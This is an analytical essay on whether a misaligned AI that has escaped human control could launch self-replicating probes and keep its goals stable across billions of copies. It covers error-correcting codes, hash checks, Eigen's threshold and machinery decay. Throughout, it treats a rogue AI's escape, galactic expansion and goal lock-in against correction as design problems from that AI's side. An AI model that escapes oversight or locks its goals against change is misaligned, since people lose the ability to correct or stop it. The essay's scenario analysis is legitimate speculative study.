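# Goal drift and fragmentation in a rogue AI's self-replicating probe lineage

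## The scenario: how many copies, how many generations, how much delay

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Nobody has built one. Astronomers have argued about such probes since around 1980, mainly because of the Fermi paradox. The probes could fill the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, yet there is no sign of any.

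Suppose a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, escapes human control and builds the same kind of machine. It launches a probe, and the probe's descendants spread from star to star. All the probes and installations that descend by copying from that launch form a lineage. The lineage might remain a single agent with a single goal for millions or billions of years. It might also undergo goal drift, a change over time in what an AI pursues, whatever the cause. Or it might fragment, dividing into branches (sub-lineages) that no longer act for a common goal or under a common policy. Most of the evidence on these possibilities is theoretical, because only the behaviour of present AI systems and the reliability of present machines can be measured today.

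### From one launch to a lineage

In *Capturing the cosmos*, the physicist Olson describes fast probes spreading from Earth. They would reach every star visible to the naked eye within 1,000 years, saturate the Milky Way in less than a million, and saturate the Local Group, the Milky Way's small cluster of galaxies, in 20 million. Olson thinks a superintelligent AI is unlikely to be the launcher, because a rule that confines an AI to a small region of space should be much easier to write than a rule to make everyone happy. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) discusses a counterargument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even an AI that cares about one small place could use distant resources to build defences and computers for planning. Olson's doubt also assumes that the makers think of the rule and get the AI to follow it, but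 the makers of a misaligned AI have already failed at something similar. The launch is best treated as a premise with no agreed probability.

At each star the probe brakes, settles on an asteroid or moon, mines it, and builds a factory that makes and launches more probes. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) expects most stars to have asteroid material much like the Solar System's. Estimates of the time per copy differ widely. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) reports that Robert Freitas's 1980 design needs 500 years, largely because it gathers fuel slowly. Ellery expects a copy to take a few years at most.

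### Von Neumann's design and its two routes for error

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine can copy itself without an infinite regress. A blueprint that included itself would have to contain a blueprint of the blueprint, and so on. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies; a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it; a controller, which runs the other two in order; and a description, which is a tape of instructions for building the other three parts.

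Copying begins when the controller starts the constructor, which reads the tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the tape. Finally, the controller places the duplicate in the new machine and starts that machine. The process uses the tape first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, though von Neumann designed his machine before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

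John von Neumann set his design for a self-copying machine in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published a complete working version on a slightly richer grid. The machine's body occupies 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315. This shows that a self-copying machine is logically possible, but the claim that a spacecraft could copy itself from asteroid rock is an engineering argument that relies on an analogy with living things.

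The child receives its tape and its machinery separately, so errors can enter through either. If the copier makes a mistake in the tape, the child still works normally, because the constructor built it from the parent's sound tape. But the child carries the altered tape, so the change appears in the grandchild and every later descendant inherits it. If the tape is sound but the constructor builds a part badly, the fault usually ends with that machine, because the child builds its own offspring from a sound tape. The exception is a fault in the child's constructor or copier, which may cause the child to build faulty offspring or corrupt their tapes, passing the fault down the line.

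Von Neumann also allowed for an additional part that handles everything the machine does besides reproduce. An AI's goals would presumably be in this part. In his grid model, most disturbances wreck the machine, and damage to a constructor or copier tends to stop reproduction. A change confined to the additional part need not stop reproduction, so a probe with altered goals could keep copying itself and those goals.

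### Copies, generations and upkeep

A generation is one act of copying along a line of descent, whether the copy is made to settle a new star or to replace worn-out machinery at one already settled.

Ellery gives the local density of stars as about 0.004 per cubic light-year, or one star per cube about 6 light-years on a side, so hops of 5 light-years are reasonable. The Galaxy's disk is about 100,000 light-years across, so a line of descent that crosses it in 5-light-year hops has 100,000 / 5 = 20,000 generations from expansion alone.

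The total number of copyings is far larger. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates it at roughly the number of stars in the Galaxy, about 10¹¹. Nearly all of these copyings are on separate branches, and errors on one branch do not add to errors on another. The total affects the chance that a rare accident happens somewhere. How far a typical probe has drifted from the original depends on the number of generations in its own line, which is 20,000 or fewer from expansion alone.

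Ellery's much smaller figure, 24 generations to fill the Galaxy, is the number that would suffice if every probe always had a free star within reach. He supposes that each probe makes two offspring per round and carries on working, so the population triples each time. Summing 3 + 3² + … + 3²⁴ gives about 424 billion probes, enough for every star. But Ellery takes the early hops to last 100 years at a tenth of light speed, or 10 light-years each, so 24 hops reach only 240 light-years. A sphere of that radius holds some 230,000 stars at the local density. Long before the Galaxy is full, probes in the interior run out of free stars, and only those at the frontier, the moving outer edge of the settled region, can add new ones. Ellery allows for this crowding when he estimates the time needed. He still treats 24 as the number of generations over which error-correcting codes must hold, although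 with short hops the number should be nearer 20,000.

Upkeep also adds generations, because machinery wears out and a lasting installation has to rebuild itself. If it does so every 500 years for a billion years, it goes through 2 million generations without leaving its star, compared with the 20,000 generations of expansion. The 500-year interval is an assumption borrowed from Freitas's copying time, and the real service life of such machines is unknown. Still, over a billion years, upkeep adds more generations than expansion as long as rebuilds are less than 50,000 years apart.

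Expansion also ends early. A 5-light-year hop at a tenth of light speed takes 50 years. If copying takes another 500 years at each stop, 20,000 hops take 11 million years. If copying takes only a few years, the crossing takes about 1 million, which is Ellery's estimate. Wiley cites a range of 4 million to 300 million years from earlier work. By any of these estimates, a lineage that survives for a billion years spends most of that time in star systems it has already settled.

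Upkeep also weakens a well-known reassurance from Wiley. He points out that a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of copyings needed to settle the Galaxy, yet many people never develop cancer. He adds that deliberate engineering ought to do better than evolution. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject the comparison because one probe contains many cell-like components as well as complex software. With maintenance included, 10¹¹ sites with 2 million rebuilds each make 2 × 10¹⁷ copyings, twenty times the body's total. Wiley may still be right about engineering, but the number of copyings no longer supports his argument.

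### Direct launches to other galaxies

A lineage can avoid most of the hops by launching probes from one star directly to every galaxy within reach, as Armstrong and Sandberg describe. In their model, automated machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic coilguns, so the probes carry fuel only for braking. The part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams.

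The number of galaxies a probe can reach depends on its speed, which is limited by its ability to brake on arrival. Fission rockets can stop a probe launched at 50% of light speed, which puts about 116 million galaxies within range. Fusion rockets raise this to 80% and 762 million galaxies, and antimatter rockets to 99% and 4.1 billion. Two probes per galaxy are enough at the lower speeds, but at 99% a dust grain can destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 per galaxy. The version that needs the most energy uses about six hours of the Sun's output. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm of collectors and launches probes at all the stars of its new galaxy almost at once, so nearly every star is two or three generations from the original AI.

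The economist Robin Hanson had argued that a species spreading by short jumps would evolve, over many generations of colonies, towards fast expansion without regard for what it uses up. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that there is little room for this evolution when only a couple of steps separate the origin from any colony. They therefore find it more plausible that a single civilisation could keep its motives uniform throughout.

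They use what they call exploratory engineering, which checks a design against known physics without building it. They name dust as one of the weakest points. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, anything outside the Local Group would become hard to reach. The replicator's weight matters less than one might expect, because even at 500 tons, their upper limit, the launches would take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is short compared with the flight times.

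An AI that wanted its descendants to stay like itself would have good reason to launch this way, but slower methods also work. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives a calculation in which waves of probes spread between galaxies at a tenth of light speed. If 1 galaxy in 240,000 had started such a wave, half the universe would be full by now. Direct launches also don't reduce upkeep, since an installation two steps from home would still need 2 million rebuilds over a billion years. The flight may involve some copying too, because Olson expects that a probe coasting between galaxies for millions of years might have to refresh its stored data occasionally.

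### Light lag and the horizon

No message travels faster than light, so messages between distant parts of a lineage arrive late. The table gives one-way delays at present distances and the maximum number of messages that the Milky Way and a colony could exchange before the expansion of the universe cuts off contact. These maximums are from Olson and count a message and its reply as two.

| Separation | One-way delay | Messages before the cut-off |
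|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring stars | about 5 years | no limit |
| Opposite edges of the Galaxy | 100,000 years | no limit |
| Milky Way to the nearest large galaxy | about 2.5 million years | no limit |
| Milky Way to NGC 300, just outside the Local Group | about 6 million years | about 2,770 |
| Milky Way to the IC 342 group | about 11 million years | about 1,510 |
| Milky Way to the Perseus–Pisces supercluster | at least 230 million years | about 70 |

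These delays are long compared with the 500-year rebuild cycle. A sender goes through 200 generations of upkeep while its message crosses the Galaxy, and 400 before it can receive a reply. An order takes longer to reach a frontier that is still moving away, because it has to catch up.

The cut-off comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Light that leaves the Milky Way today can cover at most about 16.6 billion light-years, measured at present distances, however long it travels. Olson treats this as a budget. A probe that flies at a fraction *v* of light speed to a galaxy at distance *R* uses up *R*/*v* of it, and every later message between that galaxy and home uses up another *R*. The number of messages, *n*, therefore satisfies

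*R*/*v* + *nR* = 16.6 billion light-years.

The equation gives the farthest galaxy the probes can ever reach when *n* = 0, and the farthest colony that can send a single message home when *n* = 1. The first distance is 1 + *v* times the second, and volume grows as the cube of distance, so the share of the final territory that can ever signal home is 1/(1 + *v*)³. That share is one half at 26% of light speed and falls toward one eighth as the probes' speed approaches that of light.

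The permanent cut-off does not apply within systems held together by gravity, so probes in the Milky Way and the rest of the Local Group can stay in contact indefinitely. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), such a horizon exists only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. The long delays would occur even if the acceleration stopped.

Simulations of probe fleets can leave out copying errors and communication delay. Nicholson and Forgan assume that every new probe is an exact copy of its parent and that every probe always knows where all the others have been and where they are going. They acknowledge that light-speed delay makes this shared knowledge unrealistic. Their model is sound evidence about how fast probes could spread, but not about whether they would stay alike or act together.

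### Three senses of "one agent"

Whether a lineage with such delays is still one agent depends on what "one agent" means. It could mean that the installations share a goal, so that they rank possible outcomes in the same order. It could also mean that they share a policy, a rule that determines what to do in given circumstances, or that they all follow orders from one centre. A goal that refers to its holder is not shared even if every copy stores the same words, because "keep this installation running" refers to a different installation in each copy.

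Two installations with the same goal may act differently because they have learned different things. One might expect attack and fire on a strange ship that the other would let land. Olson describes the opposite case, in which expansion would continue forever if each settled galaxy found its own reason to settle the next, even while values drifted from place to place. A branch whose goals have changed might also still take orders because its neighbours can punish it. Armstrong and Sandberg make similar distinctions. They discuss uniform motives and easier central control as separate possibilities, and they also describe probes whose unchangeable programming, set by a single decision-maker, stops anyone else from building probes. The probes could enforce that rule everywhere without wider agreement on values.

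Distance mainly limits the original AI's ability to command its installations. An installation beyond the horizon can't report to the original AI or receive new orders from it, and one across the Galaxy has to wait 200,000 years for a reply. Neither limit changes the installation's goals or how it would act. Because fragmentation concerns goals and policies, a lineage can lose all contact with the original AI without fragmenting.

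## Whether the stored program can be copied without error

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes. By Wiley's account, they feared that a mutation could lead the probes to destroy their makers' home world or exceed any limit on their numbers. The probes would then spread and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. Sagan and Newman were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who took the absence of such probes as evidence that no other civilisation exists. According to Centauri Dreams, they assumed a much faster rate of replication than Tipler did. A faster rate shortens the time the probes would need to consume the Galaxy, but it has little effect on whether a mutated copy could survive and reproduce.

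In 1974, before their paper, the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested self-reproducing machines as a way of contacting other civilisations, then asked, "What if they start to mutate?" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' replies to Tipler that *Physics Today* printed in March 1982, the physicist Gregory Benford wrote that no template can guarantee a perfect copy and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines.

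Wiley reports that Tipler had already addressed mutations in the paper that Sagan and Newman attacked. Tipler agreed that mutations were dangerous but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan for them by designing the machine so that a mutated copy never becomes operational. Wiley adds that a checksum, a short number calculated from the data and stored with it, might be enough. A misaligned AI would have its own reason to include such a check, since a mutated descendant might work against its goals.

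Programs that copy themselves evolve if nothing stops them. *More Recent Developments* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, in which programs competed for memory and processor time to copy themselves. Ray made the copying slightly noisy on purpose, and nothing checked the copies for errors. Faster copiers evolved, and so did parasites, short programs that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' code. According to Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann was interested only in self-copying machines that could pass on mutations. An AI that wants its descendants to stay the same has to add protection against mutation that his design lacks.

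### Voting, codes and hashes

The simplest protection is to store every bit of the program several times. Suppose there are three copies, and each copy of a bit independently flips with probability *p* between inspections. At each inspection, a machine compares the three copies, takes the value that at least two of them share, and rewrites any copy that differs. The majority value is wrong only if two or more copies have flipped, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. Each additional pair of copies multiplies the probability of failure by at most 4*p*.

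The machine has to inspect its copies regularly, because a majority vote gives the right value only while most copies are still correct. A wrong vote is permanent, because the machine then overwrites the correct copies with the bad value.

The table applies this to a program of 10¹² bits that is rebuilt and inspected every 500 years for a billion years. The program length and the one-in-a-million flip rate are illustrative assumptions.

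| Copies of each bit | Chance of a wrong vote, per bit per rebuild | Wrong bits expected at one site | Wrong bits expected across 10¹¹ sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 6 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 20 | 2 × 10¹² |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00007 | 7 million |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 25 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00009 |

With eleven copies, there is less than one chance in 10,000 of a single wrong bit anywhere in the Galaxy.

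Error-correcting codes need less storage than triplicate copies for the same protection. Richard Hamming's code of 1950 adds three check bits to every four data bits, A, B, C and D. The first check bit is set so that it, A, B and D together contain an even number of ones. The second does the same for A, C and D, and the third for B, C and D. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it. For example, if only the first and second checks fail, A has flipped, and if all three fail, D has flipped. If only one check fails, the check bit itself has flipped. The machine then flips the faulty bit back. The code corrects any single error using seven bits, whereas storing four bits in triplicate takes twelve.

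Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 shows that, under some assumptions about the noise, a fixed multiple of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as one likes if the message is long enough. The proof doesn't show how to build codes that achieve this, but Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long an AI-run institution could preserve its goals, notes that the best current codes come close to the theoretical limit.

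An error-correcting code can fail if a block has more errors than it can handle, so the AI would also want a final test of the whole program. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, say 256 bits, and changing even one bit changes the number unpredictably. The AI calculates this number for the original program, and every probe carries it. After the copier has duplicated the tape, a checker calculates the hash of the duplicate and compares it with the stored number. If they match, the controller starts the child. A hash can't repair errors, so if they differ, the controller discards the tape and the copier tries again. A mutated copy caught this way is stillborn in Tipler's sense.

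With an ideal hash, a randomly damaged tape matches the stored number with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Even if all 2 × 10¹⁷ copies the lineage makes over a billion years were damaged, the chance that the hash would miss any of them would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰. Nobody has proved that a standard hash function behaves ideally, but one that missed errors a trillion trillion times as often would still be good enough. Damage to the stored number is fairly harmless, because it would make the checker reject good tapes rather than accept bad ones.

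Wiley supports the same conclusion with ordinary computers. Their main memory holds each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to keep rewriting it, yet undetected errors are very rare. But he gives no measured error rate, and the experience covers only decades, with machines that people maintain.

### The cost of reliable copying

Voting and hashing run on parts that sometimes fail. If there is only one voter, its failure can corrupt the result no matter how many copies it compares. Designs can instead use several voters, each feeding its own copy of the next stage, so that the result doesn't depend on any single part.

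Forethought, citing von Neumann's 1952 lectures and a 1990 paper by Nicholas Pippenger, describes how much extra hardware is needed to correct computing errors. Each small step of a computation runs on several pieces of hardware, and the most common output goes to the next step. The error rate falls exponentially as hardware is added. A computation of *w* operations therefore needs hardware in proportion to log *w* to keep its overall chance of failure constant, and the total work grows as *w* log *w*. Going from 10¹⁵ operations to 10³⁰ only doubles the overhead per operation. This mathematical result requires parts that fail independently and not too often.

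It also answers an objection in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, where Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued from thermodynamics that an infallible self-repairing system would need infinite energy. The redundancy required does grow without limit as the permitted chance of failure falls to zero, but that chance doesn't have to be exactly zero. In the table, going from nine copies to eleven makes a wrong vote about 270,000 times less likely and increases storage by less than a quarter.

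### Eigen's threshold and the comparison with cancer

In biology there is a well-known limit on how much copying error a population can tolerate. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived it in 1971. Take a sequence of *L* symbols and let *u* be the chance of an error in each symbol when it is copied. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. Suppose the original reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants. It can hold its place only if σe^(−*uL*) is greater than 1, which means that

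*u* < ln σ / *L*.

When the copying error rate is above a certain threshold, selection can't preserve the original program. Even though the original reproduces fastest, it produces perfect copies too slowly to keep up with the growing number of mutants.

If the original reproduces twice as fast as its mutants, the 145,315-cell tape of Nobili and Pesavento's machine can tolerate about one error per 210,000 cells. At the same advantage, a program of 10¹² bits can tolerate about 7 × 10⁻¹³ errors per bit. In the table, triple storage exceeds that error rate, and fivefold storage stays well below it. The tolerable error rate grows only with the logarithm of the original's advantage, so an original that reproduced a thousand times as fast as its mutants could tolerate only ten times as many errors as one that reproduced twice as fast.

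Eigen's calculation assumes that mutants survive and multiply, so that only competition can remove them. The threshold doesn't bind a lineage that destroys faulty copies before they start, because its mutants leave no offspring. Instead, the copier has to repeat failed attempts. If each tape picks up three errors on average, about one attempt in twenty succeeds. The copier can avoid most of that waste by dividing the tape into 1,000 blocks and recopying only those that fail a check, which adds about 0.3% to the work. Organisms proofread and repair DNA, but they keep no separate, protected record to test a whole genome against before using it.

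Eigen's threshold concerns the stored sequence. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) proposes a different limit, a runaway build-up of errors that could involve wear in the manufacturing machinery.

Wiley's comparison with cancer looks less useful once the copying needed for upkeep is included. He counted only the copyings needed for expansion, and put the risk of a cancerous probe in the whole Galaxy at about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even without better engineering. Upkeep raises the number of copyings to the number of cell divisions in twenty human lives. If only one person in five ever developed cancer, the chance that at least one of twenty people would is about 99%, so the comparison now implies that a cancerous probe will almost certainly appear.

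But we can't infer much from either version about probes that check their tapes. The rate at which cells become cancerous reflects how well evolution has protected them, while a hash check can be strengthened by using a longer hash. Wiley's engineering argument is stronger, although it depends on errors being independent and on the checks themselves working.

### Where the guarantee stops

The figure of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ applies to random damage to the tape when the checker works and the reference number is sound. It excludes accidents that corrupt all the local copies and also defeat the check. If such an accident happened once in a trillion copyings, it would happen 200,000 times in 2 × 10¹⁷ copyings. For the expected number to fall below one, the chance per copying would have to be less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The real risk depends on these rare shared failures, which nobody can yet estimate because nobody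 has tested any machine to that standard.

Forethought acknowledges the problem with the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages every bit at once. It proposes keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. Large accidents are easier to notice than small ones because they leave visible damage or stop the system working. An installation could request a clean copy from a neighbouring star and receive it in about ten years, well within a 500-year rebuild cycle. Comparing hashes would take even less effort, since the message need contain only 256 bits. This protects against local accidents but would not help much against a fault in a type of chip that every installation uses, because the neighbours might have suffered the same damage.

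A faulty checker could also let errors through. Suppose a checker fails in one copying in a billion, and a tape is damaged in one copying in a billion. If the two are independent, they coincide in one copying in 10¹⁸, or an expected 0.2 times in the whole history of the lineage. A second checker with the same failure rate would reduce this to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but only if its faults were independent of the first's, which probably requires a different design. If an altered tape that gets through includes a new reference number or changed instructions for the checker, later checks may preserve the mutation as well as they preserved the original.

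Wiley expects an intelligent parent to provide a further safeguard, because a probe at least as clever as a human should recognise when one of its offspring is badly abnormal. He suggests that anyone who can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans turning into a galactic cancer should dismiss the idea for probes too. Such a parent might notice a fault that a hash check had missed, but its judgement depends on its own program. If its goals had already changed, it might see nothing wrong with a child that shared them.

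A probe that shuts down to save power on a long flight can't compare its copies and rewrite the bad ones, so radiation damage accumulates. At the flip rate used in the table, 0.2% of the stored bits in each copy would have flipped after a million years. Voting among eleven copies on arrival would leave an expected 0.03 wrong bits in the whole program. After 230 million years, the minimum flight time to the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, about 30% would have flipped, and voting would leave 8% of the program wrong. An ideal error-correcting code could still recover the whole program from the same amount of storage, since the minimum for that error rate, by Shannon's theorem, is about 8.4 times the program's length. The actual rate would depend on the probe's shielding and memory, and one particle can flip several neighbouring bits, so the copies would have to be kept apart. Waking occasionally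 to correct errors would help more than adding copies. If the damage is too great to repair, the hash check should stop the probe from starting its factory, so the lineage would usually lose that probe without producing one with new goals.

None of these methods can detect a mistake in the original. For example, a counter that stores the time as a 64-bit number of microseconds runs out after about 585,000 years. Ordinary tests probably wouldn't run long enough to reveal the fault, every copy would pass its hash check, and installations that had counted from the same date would all fail at the same time. Exact copying can therefore make a lineage more vulnerable, because every installation has the same weaknesses. It would also preserve a badly specified goal, which the hash checks would not detect.

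The AI could correct such mistakes by changing its program, but it would also have to change the reference number. The hash would then protect the new version as strongly as it did the old. Taylor and Dorin report that Tipler saw updates as an advantage of self-replicating probes, because radio instructions for building the latest devices could keep them from becoming obsolete. However, any means of updating the program could also be used to alter its goals. The AI could forbid all changes, but then it could never fix a flaw like the counter. If it allows them, the program's safety depends on the judgement of whoever approves each change, and learning may have shifted that judgement even though every stored bit is correct.

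## Whether the machinery degrades even when the program does not

A hash check can confirm that a child carries the right tape, but it doesn't test the child's drills, furnaces and robot arms. The parent's machines built those, and no machine cuts, weighs or welds with perfect accuracy. If the child's tools come out slightly worse than the parent's, the grandchild's may be worse still, even if every bit of the program is correct. Kowald, a researcher on ageing, argues that this would halt any lineage that sensible builders would launch. He offers this as the reason no alien probe has turned up in the Solar System.

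### Orgel's error catastrophe

The argument starts from living cells. A cell's DNA holds the instructions for its proteins, and large molecular machines called ribosomes read working copies of those instructions and assemble the proteins. Ribosomes themselves contain many proteins, so they build parts of the next ribosomes. In 1963 Leslie Orgel pointed out that an inaccurate ribosome could put mistakes into new ribosomes, which would then make more mistakes of their own, until protein production collapsed. This runaway loss of quality, called an error catastrophe, can happen even if the DNA stays intact. *Escalation of error catastrophe for enzymatic self-replicators* (Obermayer and Frey, 2009) uses the same term for the loss of copied information, which is the problem behind Eigen's threshold.

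Cells make proteins much less accurately than they copy DNA. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives typical error rates of 1 in 10,000 for ribosomes and 1 in 100 million for DNA replication. Yet cells don't usually collapse. Kowald cites mathematical models from 1974 and 1975 that explain why. Ribosomes get worse every generation until they fail if their accuracy is below a critical level, but above that level their error rate becomes steady.

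A simple equation shows how both outcomes can arise. Let *e*ₙ be the error rate in generation *n*, let *a* be the rate at which even perfect machinery would err, and let *b* be the number of new errors that each inherited error causes. Then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *a* + *b* *e*ₙ.

If *b* is 0.5, the error rate levels off at 2*a*. If *b* is 1.05, it passes 2,600*a* after 100 generations and keeps growing. The threshold is *b* = 1, where each inherited error causes exactly one more.

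Orgel's theory predicted that old cells would contain more faulty proteins than young ones. According to *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, many experiments on various organisms did not support this. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* cites examples from the 1980s, including human cells that made no more errors in their proteins after many divisions in culture, though it questions many of these tests. Some other studies of cultured mammalian cells did find an increase in errors. Bacteria are better evidence for stability, because with continuous repair they can keep dividing indefinitely. They show that machinery can rebuild itself without getting worse, but they are only an analogy for a factory on an asteroid.

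Von Neumann's theory also has a complexity threshold. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that machines below it can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build others at least as complex as themselves. This doesn't answer Kowald's argument, because the cells in von Neumann's grid have discrete states and so, unlike physical parts, can't be slightly the wrong size.

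### Kowald's toy model

Kowald says that too little is known about self-replicating machines for a realistic model, so he uses a toy one. A probe's working quality *S* starts at 1 and falls by a fixed proportion with each generation:

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ, with *q* = 0.95.

Worse machinery takes longer to build a copy, and below a critical quality, *S*d = 0.1, it can't build one at all. The copying time in years is

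*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*d), with *k* = 425.

He chose *k* so that the first copy takes 500 years, as in Freitas's design. Stars are 5 light-years apart and probes fly at 1% of light speed, so each flight takes another 500 years. The table follows a line of probes outward.

| Generation | Quality | Copying time (years) | Distance (light-years) | Time since launch (years) | Time without decay (years) |
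|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 850 | 50 | 11,600 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1,640 | 100 | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 3,710 | 150 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 14,900 | 200 | 143,500 | 40,000 |
| 44 | 0.105 | 91,000 | 220 | 324,000 | 44,000 |

The 45th copy is impossible because quality has fallen to 0.099. Expansion therefore stalls just short of 225 light-years, and the last four hops take longer than the first forty.

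The 5% loss is not based on any measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. In this model, copying fails after ln *S*d / ln *q* generations. If the loss is 1% per generation, the lineage can last 229 generations and travel about 1,100 light-years. To cross the Galaxy in 20,000 hops, it would have to keep the loss per generation to about one part in 9,000.

Upkeep is even harder than expansion, which is the only case Kowald considers. An installation that rebuilds itself with its own tools faces the same problem even if it never leaves its star. If it rebuilt every 500 years and lost 5% each time, it would fail at the 45th rebuild, about 22,500 years after the first machinery started work. To last a billion years, it would have to get through 2 million rebuilds and keep the loss at each one to about one part in a million.

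The model also predicts failure for every value of *q* below 1, however close, because it leaves out the stable regime that the biological models contain. Kowald accepts this. He uses the model only to show what happens to a probe below the threshold, and he argues separately that probes would be below it.

Decay in the machinery stops a lineage without changing its goals, because a probe with worn-out tools cannot reproduce but still has the program it received. The main exception would be decay in the computers that run the program, whose errors the voting and hash checks of the stored program would have to catch.

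### How measurement stops errors from accumulating

Suppose a factory makes each new rod by matching it to the parent's rod, with a random error of about a thousandth of a millimetre. The errors add up as a random walk, so after 2 million rebuilds the rod is typically off by 1.4 millimetres. If the tape instead states the rod's length as a number, and the factory measures every rod and scraps any that is off by more than a thousandth of a millimetre, the two-millionth rod is as good as the first. In Kowald's model, this means quality is 0.95 in every generation instead of 0.95ⁿ, and copying always takes 500 years.

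Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies to Kowald that error-correcting codes would protect the program and that precision measurement and calibration would protect the machinery. *RepRap*, a paper on a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts, distinguishes replication from mere reproduction. A machine that replicates makes a copy that is within specified tolerances and works as well as the original, while one that reproduces makes an approximate copy, perhaps with significant errors. By these definitions, Kowald's probes merely reproduce, but a lineage that measures its parts could replicate.

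The measuring instruments need protection too. If each factory copied its ruler from its parent's, the ruler would drift over generations, and so would every part made with it. Physical standards can drift even under careful management. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. Over a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms, and nobody could tell which had changed.

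Today's units avoid this because they are defined by physical constants. A second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of a particular radiation from caesium-133 atoms, and a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Caesium atoms are the same everywhere, so an installation could recreate both units from instructions on its tape without inheriting a ruler.

Tools can even improve from one generation to the next. Engineers have long made flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy, by grinding three metal plates against one another in pairs. Two plates can fit together if one bulges and the other is hollow, but all three pairs can fit only if all three plates are flat. A worn drive screw can still put a cutting tool in the right place if a sensor measures the tool's position and a controller turns the screw until that position is correct. In both cases the new part doesn't inherit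 the fault in the machine that made it, which keeps *b* below 1.

Measurement protects only the properties that the factory checks. A weld of the right size may hide a crack, and an alloy may contain an impurity not mentioned in the description. If such a flaw causes a worse one in the next generation, the decay can continue undetected. The factory could catch many of these faults by running each new machine before relying on it, and it could try again after a failure if it kept the old machinery until the new had passed. The inspecting instruments could also share a fault, so a careful designer would use several kinds, as with the checkers for the tape.

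Experience with real machines is very limited. Hackaday's *reprap universal constructor achieves self replication* (2008) reports that a RepRap printer made the parts for a second printer, which then made parts for a third. The parts were plastic, and the printers did not assemble their own copies. Ellery's *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022) reports that his group had 3D-printed electric motors but had not yet printed active computing devices.

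Computing hardware may be the hardest part to keep up to standard. Ellery proposes storing a probe's program in magnetic core memory, an old technology that uses small magnetised rings, resists radiation and needs only simple materials. It holds about a million bits per cubic metre, so one copy of the 10¹²-bit program assumed earlier would fill a million cubic metres. An AI would presumably need something closer to modern chips, which must be made much more precisely.

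### Whether the builders would pay for precision

Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe above the threshold, but claims that nobody would want to. He guesses that intelligent beings live for a few millennia at most, even if they abolish ageing. A probe travelling at 1% of light speed needs 20,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away, even if its machinery never decays. Distant stars also pose less of a military threat and add less to what the builders already know, so the builders have little reason to make copies that work beyond their own neighbourhood.

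They would care more about fast copying. Very inaccurate tools slow copying because nothing works properly, and very accurate ones slow it because they require extra checks and equipment and lead to more rejected parts. Kowald infers that the fastest design lies somewhere between, at an accuracy too low to prevent an error catastrophe, but he supports this with a sketched curve rather than data. Accurate tools also save time by producing fewer parts that fail later, so the fastest design could be accurate enough to prevent an error catastrophe.

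Even if he is right about the builders he has in mind, his argument doesn't apply to an AI with very long-term aims. Such an AI has no natural lifespan, and a star that its probes reach in a million years may matter to it as much as one they reach tomorrow. If the precision needed doubled the copying time from 500 to 1,000 years, crossing the Galaxy in 20,000 hops at Kowald's speed would take 30 million years instead of 20 million. The extra 10 million years is 1% of a billion-year future, and the added precision would keep the lineage from dying out within 225 light-years.

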